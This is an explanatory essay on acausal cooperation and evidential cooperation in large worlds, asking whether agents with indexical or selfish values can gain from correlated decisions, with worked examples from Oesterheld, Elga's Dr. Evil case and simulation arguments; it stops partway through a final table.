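# Indexical Values, Idiosyncratic Values and Acausal Cooperation

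## What are acausal cooperation and indexical values?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact one another. It relies on the correlation between their decisions. Because the agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the others choose. The idea belongs to decision theory and game theory. Philosophers had discussed the basic argument by the 1970s, and Douglas Hofstadter named it "superrationality" in 1983. Since 2017, a small literature has applied it to agents scattered across a universe far larger than the part anyone can observe.

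Most of that literature is about agents with aims for the world at large, such as less suffering or more art. Plenty of agents also want things for themselves, such as to eat well, live long or own more. These values are indexical because what they refer to depends on who holds them, just as the reference of "I", "here" and "now" depends on the speaker. It is far from obvious that someone with only indexical values can gain anything from the choices of strangers they can never contact. Whether they can depends on what exactly the correlated agents have in common.

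### The donation game

The simplest case is a game that Oesterheld (2017) adapted from Hofstadter in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each must reply C or D without talking to the others. Each C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. The organizer has picked people who think alike about strange problems like this one, and tells them so. They play once, and each cares only about her own bank balance.

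If everyone replies C, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone replies D, each gets $5. A lone D among nineteen Cs earns $43, and a lone C among nineteen Ds earns nothing. If *k* of the other players reply C, a player gets 2*k* dollars for replying C and 2*k* + 5 for replying D, so D pays $5 more whatever *k* is. Game theorists say that D dominates C. But if all the players act on this argument, each gets $5 instead of the $38 they could have had by all replying C.

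Whether to act on it depends on one's decision theory. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects and ignores what the act merely indicates. A player's reply has no effect on the other replies, so a follower of CDT assigns the others the same probability *p* of cooperating whichever way she replies. She compares 38*p* with 38*p* + 5 and sends D. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, counting both what it indicates and what it causes. She needs the probability that another player cooperates given that she does, *p*, and given that she does not, *q*. She compares 38*p* with 38*q* + 5 and sends C whenever *p* − *q* is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13.

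The correlation between the two decisions is *p* − *q*, which is how much more likely another agent is to do something if you do it than if you don't. It is 1 for exact copies deciding in identical circumstances. For them, D still pays $5 more than C for any fixed set of replies, but this dominance argument loses most of its appeal because the only possible outcomes are that all twenty players choose C or all twenty choose D. Small differences between the players, such as a lost childhood memory or a letter printed in another font, lower the correlation only slightly, but it falls further as the differences begin to affect the players' reasoning.

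Correlation here concerns what an agent should expect before she decides, not how often choices match. Oesterheld points out that two agents who made the same choice every time would show no correlation in the resulting data, since nothing would vary. The correlation also depends on the agent not knowing what the others will do. Suppose a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She can then learn almost nothing about their replies from her own, so *p* and *q* are nearly equal and the evidential case for C fails. Experiments on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a two-player counterpart of this game, show a pattern that would fit evidential reasoning. Participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected and 84% when they knew the other had cooperated, but only 63% when they did not know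 the other's choice. The usual explanation is irrationality, so this is weak evidence that people reason evidentially.

When Hofstadter ran a game of this kind with twenty of his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated, several of the six for reasons unrelated to correlation. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over it but could not answer the causal argument that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

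Many professional philosophers side with Nagel. In Newcomb's problem, the classic test case, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box that holds a small, certain sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that the player would take that box alone. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers would take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20% would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory leaned further toward taking both.

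A common objection to EDT uses a medical example. Suppose people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, but only because a certain gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, while gum itself protects slightly against them. Refusing the gum to avoid bad news looks foolish. Oesterheld has two replies. First, the correlation in the gum case comes from a cause acting on the choice, whereas in the donation game it comes from two minds running similar reasoning, and some decision theories count only the second kind. Second, if someone decides about gum by applying EDT to the medical study, that reasoning already explains her decision, so the decision may give her very little evidence about her genes. Neither reply would persuade a committed causal theorist, but together they make it hard to dismiss cooperation in the donation game as the same mistake as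 refusing the gum.

### From twenty players to a very large universe

The conditions for this kind of cooperation seldom hold on Earth. People differ too much in how they reason, and they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices supply. Oesterheld therefore considers agents we cannot observe. Light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach us since the big bang, but there is no reason to expect matter to stop at that distance. Space is infinite on one of the most popular cosmological models. Eternal inflation, in which new universes keep forming, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics also imply vast numbers of worlds. If any of these theories is right, intelligent life has probably arisen a great many times in places that no signal from here will ever reach, and some of those beings must reason about decisions much as a given human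 does. None of this is certain, but Oesterheld argues that someone who gives it even odds still has grounds to give the possibility a lot of weight, because for most values her choice matters far more if the correlated agents exist.

A large number of agents can make up for weak correlation. Suppose that 99.99% of distant agents do not correlate with you at all, and that your cooperating raises each remaining agent's chance of cooperating by only one percentage point. If a billion agents remain, you should expect ten million more cooperators if you cooperate than if you don't. In a donation game of that size, the correlation needed to justify sending C would drop from 0.13 to a few billionths. An infinite population is harder to handle, because infinite totals could make every act equally good. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of Oesterheld's argument by the research group Center on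 Long-Term Risk (CLR), treats this as a puzzle for nearly all reasoning about total consequences, not just this argument.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld called multiverse-wide superrationality in 2017, is the proposal to cooperate with distant agents who reason similarly to us. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) bases it on two premises. The first is that the universe probably contains many agents similar enough to us that our actions are evidence about theirs. The second is that these agents have differing goals, so everyone could do better if each served a mixture of goals instead of only their own. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering is left. She can either reduce it by one more unit or do a hundred units of good by the standards of distant agents who value art and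 discovery. Elsewhere, an art lover lives where art is flourishing but suffering is neglected. If the two reason alike, her decision to help the art lover's cause is evidence that the art lover will help hers, and both do better. EDT supports this reasoning, and according to Treutlein, so do functional decision theory and some variants of CDT. Neither party has to simulate the other, which distinguishes ECL from most versions of acausal trade.

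Some people who accept the decision theory behind ECL still doubt ECL itself. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, suspects that agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would leave few partners worth trading with.

The donation game also differs from the universe at large. Its players were egoists who benefited from cooperation because the organizer credited the other players' accounts for each C. No civilization beyond our horizon can send anything to Earth. Oesterheld therefore lists caring about what happens in distant regions as a precondition for joining in, and notes that some agents will fail to meet it because they are egoists. An agent benefits from another's action only if there is a transfer, meaning that the action increases the agent's payoff as measured by the agent's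 own values.

### Thoughts about oneself

The philosophical work that makes sense of egoism here began as work on belief. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and looked in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". No description can replace the "I". Believing that John Perry was making a mess would have made him stop only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". The same applies to a description such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store". "Now" is equally hard to replace. A professor who has known all morning that the meeting starts at noon gets out of his chair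 when he realizes that it starts now.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, supported this point with a story of two gods who know every fact about their world. One sits on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other sits on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of them he is. So what they don't know cannot be a fact about the world. Lewis then extended the argument to desire. Both gods might want the world to be exactly as it is without caring which god they are. If one of them began to want to be the god with the manna, he would gain a desire to have a certain property, without wanting the world to be any different.

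Let *w* be a complete history of the universe and *i* an individual in it. The pair (*w*, *i*) is a centered world, meaning a world with one inhabitant marked as "me". W. V. Quine had tried out a version of this device to describe a cat, chased by a dog, in a world full of similar cats and dogs. The cat wants a centered world whose marked cat is on the roof, not just any world in which some cat reaches the roof. An agent's values can then be written as a function *u*(*w*, *i*). A value is non-indexical if it doesn't depend on *i*, so that *u*(*w*, *i*) equals some *v*(*w*), and indexical if changing *i* while holding *w* fixed can change the result. For a pure egoist, *u*(*w*, *i*) is the amount that *i* consumes in *w*. Lewis thought that decision theory stays almost the same when probabilities and utilities are attached to centered worlds instead of worlds.

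Suppose two egoists, Ann and Bo, live on planets that will never be in contact. Both sincerely accept the sentence "I want more for me", and the function *u* is the same for both. But Ann likes a history of the universe in which she feasts and Bo goes hungry, and Bo does not. So they want different states of the world even though their values have the same form.

Philosophers of mind discuss the same two senses of agreement in the case of Heimson, a madman who believes that he is David Hume. Hume also believed that he was Hume, and Heimson's head may match Hume's in every relevant way, so in one sense the two believe alike. Suppose that Heimson then convinces his psychiatrist. The psychiatrist now believes that Heimson, not he himself, is Hume, so he agrees with Heimson in another sense, which Lewis calls "equally legitimate". Ann and Bo agree in the first sense, while Ann and a friend who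 wishes her well agree in the second.

Perry and Lewis described the first kind of agreement differently. Perry held that people who all think "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state but believe different things, while Lewis held that they believe the same thing, a property that each ascribes to himself. The argument continues. When a journal devoted an issue to whether any indexicals are essential, Perry (2022) answered in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* that some are, in the sense he had meant. The dispute hardly matters for cooperation, since on either account Ann and Bo reason in parallel and want different outcomes.

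Correlation requires only the first kind of agreement. CLR gives the example of an agent who stands to win apples, which she loves, and another who stands to win money, which he loves just as much. They face the same decision, so their differing values need not stop them from deciding alike. But without something like the organizer's payments, Ann gains from what Bo does only if his action brings about a state of the world that she wants.

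Oesterheld illustrates the mechanism with a joke. A player called Dennis sees that his reasoning will be mirrored, so he settles on the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". The rule fails because Dennis makes the exception only because he is Dennis, and Dana, mirroring that reason, exempts anyone called Dana. One egoist's reasoning carries over to another in form, with a new person in the place of "I". *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an essay by the research group Forethought on funding things that many people value a little, says that someone who cares only about personal consumption shares that value with no possible trading partner. This is right about the outcomes wanted but wrong about the form of the value, which may be one of the most widely shared there is.

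### Indexical, selfish, idiosyncratic

"Indexical", "selfish" and "idiosyncratic" describe different properties of a value. A value is indexical if one can't state its object without mentioning the holder, and selfish if it aims at the holder's own good. It is idiosyncratic if only one or a few agents hold it. For the purposes of cooperation, this count includes only agents who want the same state of the world, not everyone who would express their value in the same sentence.

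| Value | Indexical? | Selfish? | Which distant agents want the same outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| My consumption | Yes | Yes | None |
| My daughter's welfare | Yes | No | None, unless they value everyone's welfare |
| People exactly like me, wherever they are | Only if "like me" cannot be spelled out | Arguably | Those exactly like me, and anyone else who happens to prize that type |
| Societies living by one culture | No, if a description fixes the culture | No | Those who prize that way of life |
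| The flourishing of any being | No | No | Possibly a great many |

An indexical value can be entirely unselfish, as when a parent wants their own child to do well. The value is still indexical if the parent replaces "my child" with the child's name, Maria, because a name refers to a particular child through some connection with her. Lewis held that having an attitude about a particular individual mostly requires a causal link of that kind. An agent beyond all contact with Maria could want good things for every child, or for any child who fits some description, but could not care about her in particular.

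The middle row is hard to classify because it depends on what "exactly like me" means. If the phrase abbreviates a long list of traits, then anyone could in principle hold the value, and my duplicates and I all want more people of that type, wherever they are. Forethought uses a similar case, in which people want to fill galaxies with simulations of themselves and place almost no value on other people's simulations. That wish seems as self-centered as wanting to consume more, but an exact copy far away can further it. If instead I want to go on living myself, and a duplicate would be somebody else, the value belongs in the first row.

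Cultural values divide in the same way. Someone who wants there to be societies living by a certain code, with particular rites and music, can write the code down, and a stranger in another galaxy could adopt the same goal. Someone who wants "my people's ways" to flourish, whatever those ways are, has a value of the same form as a rival patriot's, but the rival may detest the outcome this person wants. Forethought notes that there is a spectrum from such local attachments to the flourishing of any being. At the far end are consensus goods, which all or most agents value at least a little wherever they exist.

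## Can agents who care only about their own consumption gain from correlated choices?

Egoists can gain from correlated choices, but only if other agents' acts affect what they consume. In the donation game, for example, players with no goodwill toward one another still expect to end up richer by replying C. Oesterheld also describes a version with twenty pure sadists, whom the organizer rewards with hours of torturing someone instead of dollars. Each sadist has the same reason to cooperate as the original players, although the moral choice would be to defect and limit the total amount of torture.

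In another of his games, three players reason alike, cannot communicate, and care only about how much cake they eat and of which flavor. The first likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and owns one cake of each. The second likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and owns three vanilla cakes. The third likes both equally and owns one strawberry cake. Under CDT, each would keep everything. But if they post cakes to one another so that the first has one strawberry and two vanilla, the second has one strawberry and the third has two vanilla, their payoffs rise from 3 to 5, from 3 to 4 and from 1 to 2. Other exchanges would also benefit all three, so it is hard for them to know which one to expect. Still, agents who care only about their own consumption can gain here, provided they can send each other goods.

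### How large the transfer must be

Two agents each choose once, without contact, between keeping a benefit *s* (defecting, D) and giving the other a benefit *t* (cooperating, C). An agent's payoff is *s* if she defects and 0 if she cooperates, plus *t* if the other agent cooperates.

Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other cooperates given that she does, and P(C|D) the probability that the other cooperates given that she defects. A follower of EDT compares two expected payoffs:

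- Cooperating: P(C|C) × *t*
- Defecting: *s* + P(C|D) × *t*

Cooperating is better if (P(C|C) − P(C|D)) × *t* is greater than *s*. Dividing by the correlation gives Oesterheld's condition:

*t* > *s* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

The benefit to the other agent, *t*, must exceed the benefit forgone, *s*, divided by the correlation. With perfect correlation, any *t* larger than *s* is enough. In Oesterheld's example, whatever one agent does, the other is 80% likely to do the same. The correlation is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so *t* must be more than 5/3 times *s*.

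Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, describe a game of this kind in which two copies, each caring only about its own payoff, can either take $1 or give the other $2. Suppose their choices were imperfectly correlated, so that the other copy cooperated with probability 0.8 if you cooperated and 0.2 if you defected. Cooperating would then have an expected payoff of $1.60, and defecting $1.40. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, cooperating would yield $1.40 and defecting $1.60, so defecting would be better.

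Now suppose that nothing the other agent does can affect what she consumes, so *t* is zero. Cooperating is then worth P(C|C) × 0 = 0, and defecting is worth *s* + P(C|D) × 0 = *s*. Defecting is better by *s* even if the two agents' choices are perfectly correlated, so she should defect under EDT as well as CDT.

An egoist's choice is still evidence about what other agents choose. If she gives her resources away, she may learn that a trillion distant egoists are giving theirs away too. This isn't good news by her values, because none of those resources will ever reach her.

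A large number of agents doesn't help either if every transfer is zero. The gain from cooperating is the sum, over all the other agents, of the correlation with each one times the transfer from it, minus *s*. If every transfer is zero, that sum is zero for any number of agents. But suppose there are a billion agents, each with a correlation of 0.01. Cooperating is then worthwhile if the transfer from each is more than one ten-millionth of *s*. In a very large universe, a minute transfer could therefore be enough, so the case against the distant egoist depends on the transfer being exactly zero.

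Adding up the transfers assumes that what one agent contributes doesn't depend on what the others do. Oesterheld finds this natural for agents who never interact, although it fails for some values. For example, someone who wants a certain theorem to have at least one proof somewhere gains nothing from a second proof. The result for unreachable egoists doesn't need the assumption, because nothing other agents do, separately or together, affects an unreachable egoist's payoff.

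Treutlein's model of ECL also divides an agent's expected utility into what her own act yields and what she can expect from the acts of others. When there are many agents, the others' contribution is so much larger that Treutlein ignores the agent's own. But an egoist who has no contact with the other agents gains nothing from their acts, so all her expected utility comes from her own.

The model also sorts agents into types, defined by their values and circumstances, and assumes that what one agent gains from another depends only on their types. This assumption holds for two suffering reducers, since each gains whenever the other reduces suffering, but it fails for two egoists, since each gains only from its own eating. To include egoists, the model would have to treat each one as a separate type, however alike they were.

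### What an agent needs in order to join ECL

Oesterheld lists five preconditions that an agent must meet to gain from ECL:

1. The agent cares at least somewhat about states of the world, and not only about its own mental states or actions.
2. It cares about what happens in places where there may be other cooperators.
3. Other cooperators can work out its values in enough detail.
4. Knowing those values, they have some power to further them.
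5. If everyone cooperates in this way, everyone is better off than without cooperation.

An egoist who wants only to feel pleasure fails the first condition. One who wants a bigger estate may meet it, since an estate is part of the world, but she fails the second. Oesterheld concludes that others elsewhere would find it very difficult or impossible to benefit such an agent. When Chi and Aldred extend their argument from copies to distant civilizations, they also assume that agents care about what happens outside their light cones (the regions they can affect or be affected by).

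The companion piece, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), illustrates the same limit with ice cream. If distant partners value having ice cream themselves, we can't help them. But if they want there to be lots of green triangles in our part of the universe because they find that funny, we can make green triangles. The wish doesn't have to be moral or even sensible, as long as it concerns something we can affect.

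Oesterheld infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near. He points out that people in rich countries would usually save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and that they prefer local causes even where money would do more good abroad. These examples involve distances on Earth, so they are little evidence of how much anyone cares about other galaxies. They do suggest that people can care about distant places to different degrees, and that many care a little.

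A civilization that has never thought of other worlds can't decide to help us, but we may still be able to further its values, and doing so may be evidence that others will further ours. By contrast, nothing we do here can benefit a civilization that knows about other worlds but cares only about its own consumption.

Cooperators must be able to work out what other agents value, which is a greater worry when those agents have complicated ideals than when they are egoists. Oesterheld discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile, so that a mind which shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. He thinks this overstates the problem for ECL, because a cooperator doesn't have to match the values of one particular species, and a slightly wrong guess may benefit someone else. An egoist's wish for food and comfort should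 be among the easier values to guess, but guessing correctly doesn't help if the cooperator can't deliver the food.

Even agents who care about the whole universe may have nothing to gain from one another. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a queen in one universe wants as many paperclips as possible everywhere, and a king in another wants as many staples. Each has a hundred tons of steel. If the queen turns a ton into staples, the king gains exactly as much as she loses, so *t* equals *s*. The transfer condition then requires a correlation above 1, which is impossible. Oesterheld expects such cases to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others.

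### The Namuh-centrists

The Namuhs are an imaginary species with art, science, humor and an advanced interest in decision theory. They think about acausal cooperation more readily than humans do, but they live in a distant part of the multiverse with slightly different laws of physics, and their bodies could not exist here. They care only about Namuhs, and they don't value simulated Namuhs. Oesterheld concludes that since we can do nothing for them, it doesn't matter to us whether they decide as we do.

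He uses the Namuhs to illustrate the ability to help others, not the need to care about distant places. They are not egoists, since a Namuh might give up everything for her species. Their value need not be indexical either, if a biological description settles what counts as a Namuh. Yet the transfer from us to them is zero, as it would be to a distant egoist. So a transfer can be zero for reasons other than indexical values.

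The Namuhs are still better placed than egoists to gain from correlated choices. If other regions have laws of physics that suit Namuh bodies, agents of any species there could create Namuhs or look after them, and Namuhs in different regions could benefit one another. An egoist gains only from agents who can affect the one body she cares about.

We could also do things the Namuhs value if their values were slightly different. Suppose they cared about all conscious beings but believed that few species were conscious. If humans or other animals on Earth met their standard, our treatment of those beings would matter to the Namuhs. Oesterheld makes the same point about views that value language or free will rather than species membership.

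### Help that need not be mutual

One way out for the egoist might be that ECL doesn't require the agents you help to help you. Chi and Aldred give an example with three agents who reason alike:

| Agent | Can keep | Or can give |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $4 to B |
| B | $1 | $5 to C |
| C | $2 | $7 to A |

Only C can help A, and A can do nothing for C. But each agent can think of the decision as keeping money or giving it. A's giving is then evidence that C gives, even though their actions are physically different. If all three give, A gets $7, B gets $4 and C gets $5, instead of the $1, $1 and $2 they get if all three keep their money. By the transfer condition, A should give if her correlation with C is above 1/7. B should give if B's correlation with A is above 1/4, and C should give if C's correlation with B is above 2/5.

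Oesterheld applies the same idea to civilizations of unequal power. Suppose a civilization discovers a much weaker one and could destroy it for its resources. The weaker one can offer nothing in return for mercy. But if neither knows where it stands among all civilizations, sparing the weak is evidence that stronger ones will do the same. Even a completely selfish civilization could benefit from this, because stronger ones could reach and destroy it.

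Help can also go to agents who will never be able to return it. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares mainly about conscious experience and believes that computation alone can't produce it. Luca therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that run on computation, so their inhabitants can do nothing for him there. But he can easily further their values in his own universe, and Oesterheld thinks he should. Doing so makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will promote conscious experience where they are.

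An egoist can't use this argument if no one else can increase her consumption. Luca's choice pays off because someone can bring about what he values, and A's pays off because C can benefit her. If C couldn't affect A's consumption, the $7 would become zero, and A would get $1 for keeping and nothing for giving, whatever her choice indicates about C. A longer circle wouldn't change this, because its last member would still have to be able to benefit A. Correlation can only make it more likely that someone already able to help her will do so.

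If the others know that A is out of reach, the circle may collapse. B sees that A has no reason to give, so he can't expect the $4 from A and keeps his own dollar. C then can't expect anything from B and keeps her $2.

Oesterheld finds the same problem in a game he calls the donation ladder, in which each player can help only those further down a list. If the players know their positions, the first player defects because she sees that nobody can help her. The second foresees this and defects too, and so on down the list.

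Players can still cooperate if they don't know their positions, or if they are updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have committed to before learning their positions. An updateless No. 1 gives even though she knows she loses money by it, because before learning her position she would probably have expected to be someone who benefits. This helps egoists only if others could have reached them in some of the positions they might have occupied. If each agent is alone behind her own horizon, everyone is in No. 1's position, and a selfish agent has no reason to commit to giving.

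### The evidentialist's wager

A very large universe may give people a reason to follow EDT even if they doubt that it is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue this for altruists who are uncertain between EDT and CDT. They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which box A is certain to hold one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none, depending on what a 99% reliable predictor has predicted.

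According to EDT, taking only B is worth 9.9 lives and taking both boxes is worth 1.1, a difference of 8.8. According to CDT, taking both is better by one life. If the player has 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, and weights each difference by her credence in that theory, she compares 0.088 with 0.99 and takes both boxes.

Correlated agents can reverse this result. If others face similar problems, the player's taking only B is evidence that they will do the same and save more people. An altruist cares about those people, so this raises the stakes for her on EDT but not on CDT. The stakes on EDT would have to grow by a factor of 11.25 to outweigh her confidence in CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 other agents would be enough, even if her choice raised each one's probability of taking only B by one percentage point. They consider this number modest, citing an estimate that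 Earth alone could sustain 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives.

The argument assumes that people who are uncertain between decision theories should hedge between them, which MacAskill and colleagues admit is an open question. Someone who hedges needs a further theory of how to hedge, and she may be uncertain about that theory too, which threatens an endless regress. MacAskill and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this problem has some solution.

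"The Evidentialist's Wager" addresses "altruistic and morally motivated" agents throughout and doesn't discuss selfish ones separately. But we can redo its calculation for a selfish player by replacing each life with $1 million for herself. The stakes on EDT are still 8.8 times those on CDT, because the predictor's decision about box B affects her own wealth. Correlated players keep their own winnings, though, so those winnings don't raise the stakes for her. She should take only box B if her credence in EDT is above about 10%, whether there are no other players or 10<sup>16</sup>.

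Altruism matters to the wager because it makes other people's gains count as gains for the player, and payments to the player herself would have the same effect. In a donation game with a million other players, all perfectly correlated with her, a selfish player gains almost $2 million by sending C if EDT is right and loses $5 if CDT is right. If she hedges in the same way, she will send C even if her credence in EDT is only three in a million.

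Correlation can also lower the stakes for an altruist. MacAskill and colleagues describe a player who will give her winnings to charity and whose evil twin faces the same problem for half the money. The twin always makes the same choice as she does and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work. This halves her stakes under EDT from $9,600 to $4,800, while her stakes under CDT stay at $10,000. If she wanted the money for herself, the twin's donations would not change either figure.

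An infinite universe doesn't change the selfish player's calculation either. To compare infinite totals, MacAskill and colleagues consider larger and larger regions centered on the player and ask which act has the higher expected value in every region beyond a certain size. The stakes on EDT keep growing for an altruist as the region takes in more correlated agents, so any credence in EDT above zero is eventually enough for her to act as EDT recommends. But a selfish player's stakes stop growing once the region contains everything that can affect her own consumption.

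## Can copies, simulations or uncertainty about one's location bring gains from far away?

An egoist who knows exactly who and where she is can work out which other agents can affect her. If she might be any of several people, an agent who can affect only one of them may be able to affect her.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF). The PDF has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same letter. The PDF will treat Dup well if he goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, and torture him if he doesn't. The PDF apologizes for leaving out the recipient's name, which it had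 to do so that both men would read the same letter. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never misleads anyone.

Dr. Evil doesn't care about duplicates, so before the letter came he might have planned to ignore any threat of this kind. Elga argues that this plan fails because Dr. Evil can no longer be sure who he is. Both men remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, though only one of them did. Dr. Evil should therefore think he is equally likely to be Dup or Dr. Evil, and he should surrender.

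The threat works even though his values are wholly indexical. Let *V* be what Dr. Evil loses by giving up his plan, *T* how bad the torture would be for the person who suffers it, and *p* his credence that he is Dup. Surrendering is better for him if

*p* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

When *p* is one half, he should surrender if torture is worse than losing the plan. This does not depend on sympathy for Dup. If he were certain that he was not Dup, *p* would be zero and no threat of torture, however severe, would make him surrender.

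His calculation doesn't depend on correlation either. If he is Dup, surrendering causes the PDF to treat him well, so his best choice is the same under CDT and EDT. The PDF's plan does depend on the two men acting alike, because Dup's surrender alone would not save the Earth.

Dr. Evil's uncertainty about who he is would not be enough without the PDF. Suppose the duplicate lived in a galaxy that nobody else could reach, and neither man knew which of the two he was. Each would still get only the results of his own choices, so neither could gain from the other's choices. In Elga's story, the uncertainty matters because the PDF controls one of the two places where Dr. Evil might be.

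### Is equal credence justified?

Elga's general principle uses centered worlds that mark a time as well as a person. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Elga claims that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. He rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, even those in different possible worlds, because you would then have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as not.

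In his argument, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads while a man called Al sleeps, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. When he wakes, his credence in heads should be 10%. It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss made no difference to the duplication. The controversial step is that it should also be 10% if he learns only that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

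To defend that step, Elga imagines that the researchers let only one of the two wake up, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes already knew that someone would wake in this state, so he has learned nothing about the coin. If his credence in heads is 10% in this case too, then "tails and I am Al" must be as likely as "tails and I am the duplicate".

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) reply that the argument is circular, because the 10% in the last case is justified only if one already assumes the indifference principle. A man who fully trusted his memories of being Al would wake up sure that the coin had landed heads. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such principles usually conflate uncertainty with risk, treating someone with no idea of the odds as if he knew they were even. He adds that they tend to produce incoherence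 in some paradoxical cases.

Surrender may make sense for Dr. Evil even without exactly even odds, though. If torture would be a hundred times worse for him than losing his plan, he should surrender whenever his credence that he is Dup exceeds about 1%. The critics would have to show that he can be nearly certain he is Dr. Evil, or that he shouldn't act on any definite credence.

Elga is himself uncomfortable with the implication that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. With 300 of them, his credence in being one of these brains would be 300/302, against 1/302 for being Dup, so he should hold out. The PDF could respond with thousands of brains and Dr. Evil with millions. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also calls it unsettling that the principle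 favors situations with many duplicates of ourselves. Similar difficulties arise for the many-worlds interpretation and for cosmologies in which random fluctuations produce vast numbers of brains.

### Rewards from a simulator

A civilization that simulates people has the same kind of power over them as the PDF has over Dup. Oesterheld discusses this in an appendix that draws on the writer Paul Almond. Under EDT, a civilization's decision to run simulations is evidence that other civilizations run them too, and therefore that it is in a simulation itself. If it dreads being simulated, it has a reason not to build simulations. If it would welcome a kind simulator, perhaps one who provides an afterlife, it has a reason to build many simulations and treat the inhabitants well. Almond suggests that a civilization without the computing power could set up a legal or corporate body to make sure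 its descendants build them.

Oesterheld leaves the idea out of his main text because it matters mainly to people who care primarily about copies of themselves. But it also matters to an egoist who might be simulated, even if she doesn't care about her copies.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that an egoist can pay a cost *s* to reward the people in a simulation she runs. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she is herself in a simulation run by someone facing the same choice. The correlation between her choice and the simulator's is 0.5, and the reward would be worth 1,000 times *s* to her. Her expected gain from paying is

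0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000*s* = 5*s*

This leaves her 4*s* ahead after the cost. The three numbers are multiplied together, so making any one of them ten times smaller cuts the gain to half the cost, and she should then keep her money. If the other two stay the same, she breaks even at a 0.2% chance of being simulated, a correlation of 0.1, or a reward of 200*s*.

This calculation holds the chance that she is simulated fixed, but in Almond's argument her choice is also evidence about whether she is simulated. Suppose building kind simulations raises that chance from 1% to 2%, and a simulator would reward her with probability 0.75 if she is kind and 0.25 if she isn't. The chance of a reward then rises by 0.02 × 0.75 − 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0125, and the gain is 12.5*s*. Oesterheld warns that her choice may have a negligible effect on the chance that she is simulated. If every civilization could run vastly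 more simulations than there are unsimulated civilizations, most copies of her would be simulated whatever she did.

The correlation of 0.5 is the hardest number to defend. A selfish simulator who knows that nobody is simulating her has no reason to give anything up, like the first player on the donation ladder. The gain therefore depends on simulators who think they may be simulated too, who are updateless, or who have an unselfish reason to give something up.

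The 1% depends on how she assigns probabilities to her location. Elga's principle only covers how to divide her credence among duplicates within one possible world, not how likely a world with many duplicates is. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2011) describes the two most popular rules for assigning these probabilities. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she doesn't change the probability of each world and treats herself as a random pick from the relevant observers in it. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she treats herself as a random pick from all possible observers, which favors worlds that contain more of them.

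Suppose she starts with 99% credence that the world contains only one unsimulated original of her, and 1% that it also contains 99 simulated duplicates.

| Rule | Chance that she is simulated | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| She fully trusts her memories of an unsimulated life | 0 | 0 |
| SSA | 0.01 × 99/100, or about 1% | About 5*s* |
| SIA | 0.99/1.99, or about 50% | About 249*s* |

Both SSA and SIA have problems. Results under SSA depend on which observers count as relevant, and Armstrong notes that SIA fails if the expected number of observers is infinite, as it may well be in a very large universe.

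### Whose consumption counts as mine?

Dr. Evil and the simulated egoist care about duplicates only because they might be duplicates themselves. Depending on what she means by "me", an egoist could also count a duplicate's consumption as her own even when she knows she is not that duplicate.

| What the egoist cares about | Does an exact scan of her, woken after her death, count? | Does an unconnected distant duplicate count? |
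|---|---|---|
| This body | No | No |
| Whoever continues her life | Yes | No |
| Anyone exactly like her | Yes | Yes |

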